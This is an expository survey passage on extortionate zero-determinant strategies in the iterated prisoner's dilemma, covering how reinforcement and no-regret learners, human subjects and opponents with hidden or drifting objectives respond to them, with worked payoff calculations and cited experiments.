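
Liu and colleagues' claim that X can bring a rational opponent to any feasible equilibrium goes back at least to Hao, Li and Zhou's *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018). That paper generalises zero-determinant strategies so that X can confine the scores to a region with straight edges. For some of these strategies, Y's only best response is to cooperate fully. Hao, Li and Zhou also report that their strategies performed well in tests against a reinforcement learner. Mirani and McAvoy object that confining the scores does not determine where a learner goes, since it may never find its best response.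 The counterexample above, in which 61 per cent of learners settled on defection, supports their objection.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Q-learning to search for good strategies that remember two rounds, then played the result against zero-determinant strategies. The agents trained against classic strategies in games of 20 rounds, with a reward that combined their own payoff with their lead over the opponent. The resulting strategy mostly copies the opponent's last move, as tit-for-tat does, but it forgives a defection in the opening round and offers cooperation after two mutual defections in a row.

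Su and colleagues then stopped the learning and placed the learned strategy among seven well-known strategies and eight zero-determinant ones. Adding the zero-determinant strategies to the well-known ones had lowered the group's average payoff from 2.15 to 1.93. The learned strategy raised that average and earned more than nearly all the others. This is evidence that it does well against a range of opponents, but it doesn't show how a learner responds to extortion during play.

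The trained strategy's rules imply that it would score 1.51 against the factor-3 extortioner in an endless game, while the extortioner would score 2.52. Tit-for-tat and the extortioner would score 1 each, because they would never leave mutual defection. The trained strategy does better because it continues to cooperate some of the time, but full cooperation would have given it 1.91. A reward that counts the lead over the opponent discourages full cooperation, because the more Y scores against an extortioner, the further it falls behind.

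### No-regret learners

Another large family of learning algorithms aims at low regret. A learner's regret is the total payoff that the best single action, played every round, would have earned against X's actual moves, minus the learner's own total payoff. A no-regret learner keeps its average regret per round close to zero over a long game, whatever X does.

Against a zero-determinant strategy, this leads to defection. The argument is an inference from the definition of regret, not a published result about these strategies, but it takes only a few lines:

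1. In a round where both players cooperated, Y got 3, and defecting against the same move would have paid 5.
2. In a round where only Y cooperated, it got 0, and defecting would have paid 1.
3. In all other rounds Y defected, so there is no difference.
4. Y's regret for not always defecting is therefore at least 1 point for every round in which it cooperated.

If Y's average regret goes to zero, the share of rounds in which Y cooperates must also go to zero. Multiplicative weights is a common no-regret algorithm that chooses each action with probability proportional to an exponential function of its past payoffs. Under the standard bound, its expected regret over 10,000 rounds of this game is at most about 294 points, so Y would be expected to cooperate in no more than 3 per cent of those rounds. Over a million rounds, the limit falls to 0.3 per cent.

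X's extortionate strategy does not prevent this. By Akin's lemma, the long-run frequencies under the factor-3 strategy satisfy 4v₁ + 13v₂ = 7v₃. Y cooperates only in the outcomes counted by v₁ and v₃, so both go to zero as Y stops cooperating, and the equation forces v₂ to zero as well. Nearly every round is then a mutual defection. X's gain is still three times Y's, but both are zero. Y ends up with the same result as a player who deliberately refuses extortion, though Y is not trying to pressure X.

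The same reasoning applies to other zero-determinant strategies. Using the examples from earlier sections, the table compares a learner that adjusts its strategy step by step to raise its long-run score with a no-regret learner. Each pair gives X's score and then Y's.

| X's strategy | Y climbs its long-run score | Y is a no-regret learner |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion by a factor of 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |
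| Tit-for-tat | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Generous with a factor of 3 | 3, 3 | 0.69, 2.23 |
| Equalizer at 2 | X between 0.75 and 3.67, Y at 2 | 0.75, 2 |

Both learners are selfish and competent by their own standards. X's payoff against one is nearly four times its payoff against the other if X extorts, and more than four times if X is generous.

Regret is a misleading guide for Y here because it is calculated with X's moves held fixed. If Y always cooperates against the extortioner, X cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds and Y scores 1.91 a round. Y would have scored 3.55 by defecting against those same moves, so its regret is 1.64 a round. But X would have moved differently if Y had defected. When Y defects every time, it scores 1 a round and has zero regret.

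Policy regret corrects this by comparing Y's payoff with what Y would have earned if it had used another sequence of actions from the start and X had reacted to it. Always defecting against the extortioner earns Y 1 a round when it could have earned 1.91, so its policy regret is 0.91 a round. A learner with vanishing policy regret must score close to 1.91, which it can do only at the top of X's line, where X scores 3.73.

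Arora, Dekel and Tewari introduced the idea of policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012). They prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against opponents with unlimited memory, because a single early move might be punished for ever. If the opponent remembers only a fixed number of rounds, an ordinary no-regret algorithm can achieve low policy regret if it repeats each action for a block of rounds and evaluates each block as a whole. An extortioner does not quite meet this condition, because its next move depends partly on its own last move and so indirectly on all earlier moves. But the effect of older moves fades quickly. Under the factor-3 strategy, it shrinks by at least 42 per cent every round, and less than half a per cent remains after ten rounds. A learner that holds each action for a hundred rounds would receive an average payoff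 of nearly 1.9 for cooperating and about 1 for defecting.

Whether a deployed system gives in to extortion may therefore depend on an engineering choice made for other reasons. A sales agent that updates after every deal, using the profit from that deal, is close to the no-regret case. If its developers instead compare quarterly results under different policies, it is closer to the climbing learner.

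### Exploiting a known learning rule

X can also design its play around the algorithm Y uses. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that X can get approximately its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. This value is what X could get by committing publicly to a fixed mix of moves and letting Y choose its best reply. Against many common algorithms, X can sometimes get more, because these algorithms choose whichever action would have scored best so far and so react late when X changes its behaviour.

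The following game illustrates the method. X chooses a row and Y a column, and each cell gives X's payoff and then Y's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

X wants Y to play Right while X plays Bottom. But if X commits to Bottom, Y replies with Middle, and no fixed mix earns X more than 0. X does better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. During the first half, Y plays Left, and Middle would have lost Y many points. After the switch, Left's total soon drops below 0 too. Right always gives Y 0, so it has the best total until Middle makes up its loss at the end of the game. Y therefore plays Right in nearly all of those rounds, which earns X 2 points each time and an average of 0.9 over the whole game. Y has almost no regret, since no single column would have earned it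 more.

This kind of exploitation determines what Y does, which a zero-determinant strategy cannot do, but it requires X to know much more. X must know that Y follows its past record, and roughly how fast Y responds, so that it can time the switch. Deng and colleagues show that the exploitation fails against learners with no swap regret, a stricter standard under which Y also checks, for each action it used, whether it would have done better to play a different action every time it played that one. Against such learners, X cannot get more than the Stackelberg value. A zero-determinant strategy enforces its line against all of these learners, and X doesn't need to know which one it faces.

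In the prisoner's dilemma, neither method helps X against a no-regret learner. Defecting is Y's best reply to any fixed mix of moves by X, so the Stackelberg value is 1. Y almost never cooperates, so X cannot average more than about 1 however it varies its moves. X can exploit Y's slowness only in a game where Y's best action depends on X's.

In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli study the case where X does not know the game at the start and has to learn how to exploit Y by playing. In some games, X can find its best commitment in polynomial time if Y has no swap regret, but needs exponential time if Y follows its past record. Relying on that record makes Y exploitable, but it also means X has to wait longer to see how Y would respond to something new.

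## What can an opponent do that recognises the strategy?

An opponent Y that recognises extortion by X can refuse to cooperate, which leaves both players with the mutual-defection payoff. X loses more from this than Y does, so refusing puts pressure on X to offer better terms, but only if X can change its strategy. If X will never change, Y still does best by cooperating, however much Y knows. In experiments, people often refused to cooperate with extortionate programs. They mostly gave in when they knew they faced a fixed program and had hundreds of rounds to learn how it played.

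### Extortion as an ultimatum

The learners in the last section treat X as part of their environment. If Y realises that X might change strategy in response to Y's play, Y has what Press and Dyson call a "theory of mind" about X.

For such a Y, they argue, the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often turn down offers they find unfair.

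X makes its proposal by choosing an extortion factor. Y accepts by always cooperating and rejects by always defecting. If the factor is 3, Y earns 0.91 points a round less by rejecting than by accepting, and X earns 2.73 less.

In a repeated game, Y can recover this loss. If X relents and both players score 3 from then on, Y gains 1.09 points a round compared with accepting the extortion. At that rate, Y would make up the loss from a hundred rounds of refusal in 84 rounds.

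Press and Dyson advise X to leave its strategy running unattended if Y has no theory of mind. If Y does have one, X should watch for signs that Y is refusing and consider lowering the extortion factor, perhaps to 1. But they write that resisting is futile for Y if X really has left its strategy unattended.

Two players who both know about zero-determinant strategies could instead agree to hold each other's scores at 3, as described earlier. In an exchange with Dyson on Edge, Press adds a fixed penalty to this agreement. If one player's score drops, the other must have broken the agreement, so the injured player may lower the other's score by the same amount for the same length of time.

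### The commitment problem

A game in which each player chooses between two strategies shows why refusal sometimes works. Tit-for-tat is a convenient way for Y to refuse, because it cooperates with a fair player but ends in mutual defection with an extortioner. X's score comes first in each pair.

| | Y always cooperates | Y plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| **X extorts by a factor of 3** | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |
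| **X plays tit-for-tat** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

X does best by extorting if it expects Y to cooperate whatever happens, and by being fair if it expects Y to play tit-for-tat. Y's best reply to extortion is to cooperate, while both of its strategies do equally well against a fair X. So there are two stable outcomes: either X extorts and Y submits, or X is fair because Y would otherwise refuse. The player who commits first gets the outcome it prefers, but if both commit, they score 1 each for the rest of the game.

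An extortioner's power over an opponent that understands the situation therefore depends on convincing the opponent that the extortioner can't learn. A company could try to do this by giving its purchasing agent a fixed strategy and publishing the code. But the supplier would also have to believe that the company won't replace the agent once profits fall. The company earns 1 a round while the supplier refuses to cooperate, and could earn 3 by switching to tit-for-tat. If someone at the company is checking the results, the supplier therefore has good reason to wait for the company to switch.

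An opponent can serve the same purpose by handing the decision to someone stubborn. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment in which several groups had to reach a shared target. Subjects voted for representatives who contributed less than their share and held firm, so that the other groups' representatives had to make up the difference.

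### Unbending strategies

Y can commit to less drastic strategies than tit-for-tat. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call a strategy unbending if X's score falls whenever X raises its extortion factor, and if X's step size does not affect the scores. Against a fixed unbending strategy, an extortioner can maximise its score only by lowering its factor towards 1, where both players score the same.

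One unbending strategy is the PSO Gambler, a memory-one strategy that earlier researchers found with particle swarm optimisation, a computer search method. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after it alone defected. It cooperates 52 per cent of the time after it alone cooperated and 12 per cent of the time after mutual defection. Generous strategies are also unbending. The table gives the scores these strategies produce, with X's score first.

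| X's extortion factor | Y always cooperates | Y plays the PSO Gambler | Y is generous with a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.08, 2.89 | 2.61, 2.46 | 2.83, 2.67 |
| 1.5 | 3.31, 2.54 | 2.14, 1.76 | 2.50, 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 1.99, 1.50 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 1.91, 1.30 | 2.20, 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 1.84, 1.08 | 2.05, 1.11 |

An extortioner with a higher extortion factor is more likely to defect after both players have cooperated. When it does, the PSO Gambler stops cooperating about half the time and then rarely starts again. Both players cooperate in 71 per cent of rounds when the factor is 1.1, but in only 15 per cent when it is 3. At a factor of 3, both defect in 65 per cent of rounds. The generous strategy instead enforces its own line relating the two players' payoffs, and a higher extortion factor moves the point where the extortioner's line crosses it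 further down.

Chen and Fu show that every zero-determinant strategy with a baseline above the mutual-defection payoff and a factor above 1 is unbending. Pavlov is unbending only in games where T + S is less than 2P.

X's relation still holds in every row of the table. An unbending strategy helps Y only if X adapts, because it only removes X's reason to extort. Against an extortioner that stays at a factor of 3, the PSO Gambler scores 1.30, which is 0.61 less than Y would get by always cooperating.

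If X can change more than its extortion factor, it may not end up playing fair. Chen and Fu tested this in a donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up 1 unit of payoff so that the other gains 4. X could adjust how often it cooperated after Y cooperated and after Y defected. Against unbending zero-determinant strategies, X always learned to cooperate fully. Against some strategies that, like the PSO Gambler, always cooperate after mutual cooperation and always defect after defecting alone, X could instead learn to defect every time, depending on its starting strategy.

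Chen and Fu report that when both players adapt, even a fast-learning Y can bring about fairness, as long as it stays partly unbending. In their equations for strategies like the PSO Gambler, Y adjusts two of its probabilities but never changes the two fixed rules. This assumes part of the commitment Y needs, since a Y that cared only about its own score might abandon those rules too.

Y could also learn with fairness as one of its aims. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulates a learner that tries to raise the players' total payoff when their scores are close and to narrow the gap otherwise. In a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, only about 6 per cent of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation. Most pairs did when a fairness-minded learner replaced one of the selfish ones. Starting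 from mutual defection, the fairness-minded learner cooperates occasionally, although this lowers its own payoff, then makes its cooperation conditional until the selfish player's best reply is to cooperate too. The selfish player in these simulations could adapt, and resistance can work only if X can adapt too.

### Recognising an extortioner from its moves

Y normally sees X's moves and not its probabilities, so it has to infer the strategy from play. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, start from three conditions that every extortionate strategy meets. With the standard payoffs, they are:

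- p₄ = 0
- 3p₁ = 1 + 2p₂ + 2p₃
- p₂ + p₃ < 1

The strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) satisfies all three. Probabilities estimated from a limited number of rounds will rarely fit exactly, so Knight and colleagues measure how far the estimates are from the nearest strategy that meets the first two conditions. With the standard payoffs, their squared distance works out as

p₄² + (1 − 3p₁ + 2p₂ + 2p₃)²/17

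The distance is 0 for an exact extortioner and about 1.24 for a player that always cooperates. A small distance is not enough to identify extortion, because tit-for-tat also has a distance of 0 and a player that always defects has a distance of only 0.06. Y must also estimate the extortion factor and check that it is above 1.

Y has to defect sometimes to make these estimates, because if it always cooperates, it never sees what X does after mutual defection or after X alone cooperated. If there are no errors, a single cooperative move by X after mutual defection rules out extortion. If X defects after each of ten mutual defections, Y can be fairly sure that it isn't facing the generous strategy (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11), which would do this only about 1 per cent of the time.

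Measuring the factor takes longer. In a 20-round example by Knight and colleagues, an extortioner with the probabilities (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) appeared to have (1, 1/5, 3/8, 0). They found that some strategies were recognisable after about ten rounds, while others might need many.

Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament of 204 strategies. An extortioner with a factor of 2 outscored its opponent in 85 per cent of its matches, but averaged only 1.82 points a round and came 200th. The top strategy averaged 2.94 points and outscored its opponent in just 23 per cent of its matches. Machine-learning methods that searched for high scores produced the best strategies. By the distance measure above, these strategies were close to extortionate against weak opponents and far from it against each other. Knight and colleagues conclude that such strategies can recognise extortion and adapt to it.

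The tournament is good evidence that extortion scores badly against a mix of opponents, but weaker evidence of recognition, because the measured distance also varies for strategies that never adapt. The PSO Gambler, which came fourth, uses the same four probabilities against everyone. Its measured distance averaged 0.71, although its true distance is 0.07. Tit-for-tat's measured distance averaged 0.77, although its true distance is 0. When two players cooperate throughout a match, three of the four outcomes never occur, and Knight and colleagues fill in the missing probabilities with the player's overall rate of cooperation. A fixed strategy can therefore look extortionate against some opponents and cooperative against others.

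In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) examine how a player should respond when it knows its opponents' strategies. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew two random memory-one opponents and searched for the memory-one strategy with the highest average score against both. The squared distance of these best responses from extortion had a median of 0.17 and a maximum of 2.47. Some were nearly extortionate, but many were not, so a player that knows its opponents will often have better options than extortion.

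Glynatsi and Knight then tried a strategy that also remembers the opponent's first two moves. In 152 trials it never scored less than the best memory-one strategy and sometimes scored more. Press and Dyson's result that a longer memory gives Y no advantage applies to a single opponent. With two possible opponents, the opening moves can help a player tell which one it is facing.

Y can't use any of these methods to learn whether X is able to change, because an extortioner that will relent later can make the same moves today as one that never will. Y may have to refuse for a while to find out. Some researchers build agents that try to infer more than the opponent's strategy. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that cooperates with others if it infers that they are like itself.

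### How people respond to extortion

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 biology students in Germany each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The students didn't know how long the game would last or whether their opponent was a person. The game used the standard payoffs, and each point was worth 10 cents.

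| Program | Students | Program's score |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion by a factor of 3 | 16 | 1.92 |
| Extortion by a factor of 1.5 | 14 | 2.08 |
| Generous with a factor of 1.5 | 14 | 2.35 |
| Generous with a factor of 3 | 16 | 2.37 |

The extortionate programs outscored the students they played but earned less than the generous programs. If every student had always cooperated, the harsher extortionate program would have averaged about 3.7 and the generous programs 3. But students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68 per cent against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 facing generous programs.

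Against the harsher extortioner, cooperating 10 percentage points less often lowered a student's payoff by about 0.11 points a round and the program's by 0.29. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal to cooperate as punishment, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. The generous programs were just as random and gave students similar incentives to cooperate, so a lack of time to learn doesn't explain the difference between the programs.

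A habit of copying the other player's last move could explain much of this behaviour, though. Students cooperated 81 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time after it had defected. A student who copied the program would drift into mutual defection with an extortioner without meaning to punish anyone. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that selfish learning could not account for the students' behaviour when payoff and fairness conflicted. Their result doesn't show whether the students were punishing the program or reciprocating out of habit.

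Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students in China and varied two conditions. Half of the students played at least 500 rounds and half at least 60. Half knew they were playing a fixed computer program, while the others knew only that they had a fixed opponent. In each of the four combinations, 32 students faced the factor-3 extortioner and 32 faced the generous program with the same factor.

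| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Students knew it was a program** | No significant difference | Extortion scored 2.94, generosity 2.26 |
| **Students did not know** | Generosity scored more | Generosity scored more, by a wider margin |

Extortion therefore won only when students knew they were playing a program and played for 500 rounds. In that group, cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. The extortioner averaged 3.13 in the last 60 rounds, which is more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Students who played 500 rounds without knowing their opponent was a program cooperated less with the extortioner as the game went on.

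Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine. Another explanation, based on the commitment problem, is that refusing a program that cannot change is pointless. The experiment can't separate the two, because the instructions told students both that their opponent was a computer and that its program was fixed. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a human opponent with a fixed strategy would have had the same effect. If people give in because a machine can't change, they have a reason to resist an AI agent that retrains on its results, but they may submit to that agent too if they give in because they don't expect fairness from machines.

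People also try to extort each other. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), 102 students played 49 rounds in pairs. In some pairs, only one player could win a €10 bonus, by earning at least 10 per cent more than the other, and both knew which player that was. In other pairs, either player could win it, and the rest had no such bonus. The figures below are earnings converted into standard points.

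| | No bonus | Bonus for one player | Bonus open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Rate of cooperation | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Average score per round | 2.31 | 1.89 | 1.90 |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |

In the pairs where only one player could win the €10 bonus, 10 of the 18 eligible players won it. The players Becks and Milinski classed as extortionate earned less from the game itself than the generous players in pairs without a bonus. They earned more overall only because of the €10, which is about two thirds of what 49 rounds of mutual cooperation would have paid. Their partners often defected in response, but the extortionate players didn't become more cooperative in the later rounds. The bonus gave them a reason to hold out, and where only one player could win it, the partner knew this.

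Becks and Milinski looked for extortion only among players who had already earned at least 10 per cent more than their partners, so the comparison leaves out players who tried to extort and failed. They also acknowledge that the behaviour was not extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense.

Power over the other player can have a similar effect to the bonus. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player could have a partner replaced. Players with this power earned 27.1 cents a round if they extorted and 22.1 if they did not, while the extortioners' partners earned 16.1. Without such an advantage, extortion between people often fails. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that subjects tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash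 equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down.

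## What if the opponent's objective is unknown or changes?

X may have misjudged what an outcome is worth to Y, Y may want X to do badly, or Y's developers may change its objective halfway through the game. In each case, X still enforces the same linear relation between the two players' payoffs, as scored by X's payoff table. But X can't be sure what Y really gets from the game, or which end of the line Y will move to.

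### When X has the payoffs wrong

The equalizer (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) is meant to hold Y's score at 2. Suppose mutual defection is worth 2 to Y, not 1 as X believes. If Y always cooperates, mutual defection never happens and Y scores 2, as X planned. If Y always defects, X cooperates in a quarter of the rounds, so Y gets 5 in those rounds and 2 in the rest, an average of 2.75. X's strategy therefore rewards defection instead of making Y indifferent. If Y learns to always defect, X averages only 0.75 a round.

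The strategy still fixes the average of the numbers X used, so Y's true score is 2 plus the average error:

Y's true score = 2 + e₁v₁ + e₂v₂ + e₃v₃ + e₄v₄

Here v₁ to v₄ are the long-run frequencies of the four outcomes, and each e is the amount by which Y's true payoff exceeds the payoff X assumes for Y in that outcome. In the example, only e₄ is nonzero, and Y gains a point for every mutual defection.

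Y's score therefore differs from the target by at most the largest error. If mutual defection is worth 1.01 to Y, constant defection earns it 2.0075, barely more than 2. X's score is much less secure, because even an extra 0.0075 can lead a patient learner to defect every time.

*Misperception influence on zero-determinant strategies in iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Cheng, Chen and Hong, 2022) derives the exact conditions under which a strategy can survive a change in the payoffs. In the paper's model, both players' payoffs change from T₁, R₁, P₁, S₁ to T₂, R₂, P₂, S₂, and only X notices. X keeps using strategies that suit the old payoffs so that Y doesn't become suspicious. The conditions depend only on the two sets of payoffs, so they also apply when X is the one who is mistaken.

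Every equalizer for the old payoffs is still an equalizer for the new ones exactly when

(R₁ − P₁)/(R₂ − P₂) = (R₁ − T₁)/(R₂ − T₂) = (R₁ − S₁)/(R₂ − S₂)

This means all differences between payoffs have grown or shrunk by the same factor. X can be wrong only about the unit and the zero point of Y's payoffs. If Y's true payoffs are twice X's numbers plus 10, an equalizer meant to fix Y's score at 2 fixes it at 14.

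A weaker condition is enough if X only wants to force some linear relation, whichever it turns out to be. Every zero-determinant strategy for the old payoffs is also one for the new payoffs exactly when

(R₁ − P₁)/(2R₁ − S₁ − T₁) = (R₂ − P₂)/(2R₂ − S₂ − T₂)

For the standard payoffs, this ratio is 2. Raising P from 1 to 2 for both players lowers the ratio to 1, so that change fails both tests.

Cheng and colleagues give an example that passes the weaker test, with T = 5, R = 23/7, P = 1/7 and S = 0. Under these payoffs the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) still extorts, but by a factor of 29/15, or about 1.93, where X intended 3. The equalizer no longer fixes Y's score. It forces

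s_Y = 4/3 + (2/9)s_X

so Y now does better when X does better.

The weaker condition also holds whenever R + P = T + S in both games, as in the donation game. The scores then depend only on how often each player cooperates. A zero-determinant strategy forces a linear relation between those two rates, and so between the scores, whatever the cost and benefit of cooperating. If X knows only that it is in a donation game, it can be sure of forcing a linear relation between the scores, but it can't tell the slope.

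Cheng and colleagues suggest that X could exploit Y's ignorance with a strategy that is generous in the game Y believes in and extortionate in the real one. No strategy is both under their definitions, because an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection and a generous player with a factor above 1 sometimes does. But X can hide how strongly it is extorting Y. If Y believed the payoffs were 5, 23/7, 1/7 and 0 when the standard ones applied, it would mistake an extortion factor of 3 for one of 1.93.

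### Opponents that care about X's score

Even with a correct table, X can misjudge how Y will play. Suppose Y tries to increase

s_Y − w × s_X

where w measures how much Y minds X doing well. Two suppliers competing for the same customers might have such an objective, since one firm's profit pays for its next attack on the other.

Suppose Y's objective is its own payoff minus w times X's. On an extortionate line, each point Y gains brings X χ points, so Y's objective changes by 1 − wχ. Y therefore prefers the top of the line, which it reaches by always cooperating, if w is below 1/χ, and mutual defection if w is above it. For χ = 3, the threshold is one third. At w = 0.30, full cooperation is worth 0.79 to Y and full defection 0.70. At w = 0.35, full cooperation is worth 0.60 and full defection 0.65. This small increase in w is enough to make Y switch to defection, which cuts X's payoff from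 3.73 points a round to 1.

At exactly one third, every strategy gives Y a value of 2/3, so X has accidentally built an equalizer for Y's real objective. X could do this on purpose if it knew w, because Y's objective is a linear combination of the two scores in the table.

The table below gives the threshold for the strategies used in earlier sections.

| X's strategy | Value of w above which Y always defects | X's score below the threshold | X's score above it |
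|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion by a factor of 3 | 1/3 | 3.73 | 1 |
| Generous with a factor of 3 | 1/3 | 3 | 0.69 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Equalizer at 2 | 0 | 3.67 | 0.75 |

Equalizers are the most fragile of the four. Y loses nothing by hurting X, so any spite makes it defect every time, and any goodwill (a negative w) makes it cooperate. Tit-for-tat is the sturdiest, because Y can't lower X's score without lowering its own by the same amount.

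Harsher extortion needs less spite to defeat it. At a factor of 10, w only has to exceed 0.1. Suppose X knows nothing about w except that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. X's expected score is then

1 + 10/(2 + 3χ)

which is 3 with no extortion (χ = 1), 2.25 at a factor of 2 and 1.91 at a factor of 3. An X this uncertain about Y's motives does best by not extorting at all. If X could be confident that w was below 0.1, it could safely demand almost ten times Y's gain.

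A dislike of inequality has a similar effect. If Y counts each point of difference between the scores as a loss of k points, it prefers mutual defection once k exceeds 1/(χ − 1). For χ = 3, this threshold is 1/2.

### An objective that drifts

Suppose Y plays 9,000 rounds against the factor-3 extortioner while w rises steadily from 0 to 0.5, and Y always plays what is best for its current objective. Y cooperates for the first 6,000 rounds, until w passes one third, and then defects for the remaining 3,000. Over the whole game, X averages about 2.82 and Y about 1.61. Their gains over mutual defection are 1.82 and 0.61, still a ratio of three to one.

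If X checked only whether its relation held, it would find nothing wrong, even though its payoff had fallen from 3.73 to 1 per round. Y's earlier behaviour would not have warned X either, because Y cooperates as fully at w = 0.32 as at w = 0.

The change is abrupt because this objective is linear, so it is always highest at one end of the line. Other objectives can be highest partway along it. If Y maximises its own score minus a quarter of the square of the gap between the scores, it does best when it scores 1.5 and X scores 2.5. If that objective drifted, the scores would move gradually, and X would have time to notice.

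X could respond to the drift by lowering its extortion factor. With w at 0.5, a factor of 1.9 is low enough to make cooperation worthwhile for Y again, and it earns X 3.47 a round. But X has to know how much w has changed. A supplier can change its sales agent's objective overnight by retraining it or giving it new instructions, and the buyer sees only that the agent has stopped cooperating.

### Costs that X cannot see

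So far, each outcome has been worth a definite amount to Y at any given time. In the model by Liu and colleagues, an outcome's worth to Y also depends on Y's hidden inner value, which can change from round to round. The penalty for acting against this inner value is ε₁ for a player who cooperates while favouring defection, and ε₂ for one who defects while favouring cooperation.

X can't enforce an exact relation here because it can respond only to what it sees. If two rounds have the same moves but Y's inner value differs, X must treat them alike. Yet Y's payoff differs between them by ε₁ or ε₂, so the deviation from the relation differs too, and an exact relation would require X to reply differently to each.

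In one of their examples, the standard payoffs apply, ε₁ is 0.01 and ε₂ is 2. X wants to keep Y's score below 1 and cooperates with probabilities (0.602, 0.2, 0.202, 0). These would hold Y at exactly 1 if Y always favoured defection. For other opponents, Y's score is 1 plus two corrections:

- plus 0.01 times the share of rounds in which Y cooperates and favours cooperation;
- minus 2 times the share of rounds in which Y defects although it favours cooperation.

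Liu and colleagues tried 10,000 strategies for Y and report that Y's score always stays below 1. With the corrections, however, a Y that always cooperates sincerely scores 1.01, which is the bound that holds against every Y. Their theorem requires a sufficiently large difference between the two costs, but no difference is large enough to rule out an exception when Y hardly ever defects.

An error of 0.01 is harmless in itself, but the gap between the best and the worst case is much wider, because a Y that always defects against its own inner value scores −1. X can still cap Y's score but loses almost all control over how far below the cap it falls.

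Liu and colleagues argue that changing the numbers in the payoff table can't capture these costs, because inner values respond to how the game goes. Their model therefore differs from one in which Y has a fixed w and X could write down Y's objective once and for all.

### Payoffs that change from round to round

The stakes can also vary, even if both players know them. Suppose the payoffs are standard in even rounds and doubled in odd rounds. Tit-for-tat no longer makes the scores equal. Y can defect in every double round, when exploiting X pays 10, and cooperate in every standard round, when X retaliates but less is at stake. Y then averages 5 a round and X averages 2.5. Constant cooperation would have given each of them 4.5, so Y has a reason to do this even if it doesn't care about beating X.

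X can repair the strategy by making its reply proportional to the stakes. After a double round it plays tit-for-tat, (1, 0, 1, 0). After a standard round it plays (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0), so it retaliates or forgives only half the time. Against the same Y, both players now average 3.

*On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* (Nakamura and Ueda, 2026) calls such a strategy a partial zero-determinant strategy. It depends on the last round's moves and stakes but not on the current stakes, and it works under any rule for how the stakes change. X needs two moves that pass Ueda's test whatever the stakes. For equal scores, defecting and cooperating pass the test in any prisoner's dilemma that treats both players alike, so X can always force equal scores this way in such games.

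X needs to learn each round's stakes only after the round, but it has to know in advance how high they can go. Its chance of cooperating can't change by more than 1, so the largest possible deviation limits the step size for every round. If X plans for double payoffs and a round has quadruple payoffs, it can't retaliate strongly enough.

Nakamura and Ueda mention several other studies in which the environment switches between better and worse states, often because the players defect. One is *Design of generalized zero-determinant strategies in time-variant game environment* (2026), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues.

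Their own subject is a harder case, which McAvoy and colleagues introduced. The game alternates between two states, and the players swap roles each time, like the batting and fielding sides in baseball. The game is symmetric and a prisoner's dilemma on average, although neither state need be. This is one of the examples they simulated, with X's payoff first:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
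| Both cooperate | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Only X cooperates | 1, 4 | −1, 6 |
| Only Y cooperates | 6, −1 | 4, 1 |
| Both defect | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |

The payoffs in the two states average to the standard payoffs. Yet Y can beat tit-for-tat by repeating the cycle cooperate, defect, defect, cooperate, timed so the first defection falls in state A. Y then averages 2.5 and X averages 2.

In this example, X's lead over Y in state A is 4 after mutual cooperation, −3 when only X cooperates, 7 when only Y cooperates and 2 after mutual defection. Nakamura and Ueda prove that tit-for-tat forces equal scores exactly when the two leads after matching moves add up to the same total as the two leads after different moves. Here the totals are 6 and 4, so tit-for-tat does not force equal scores.

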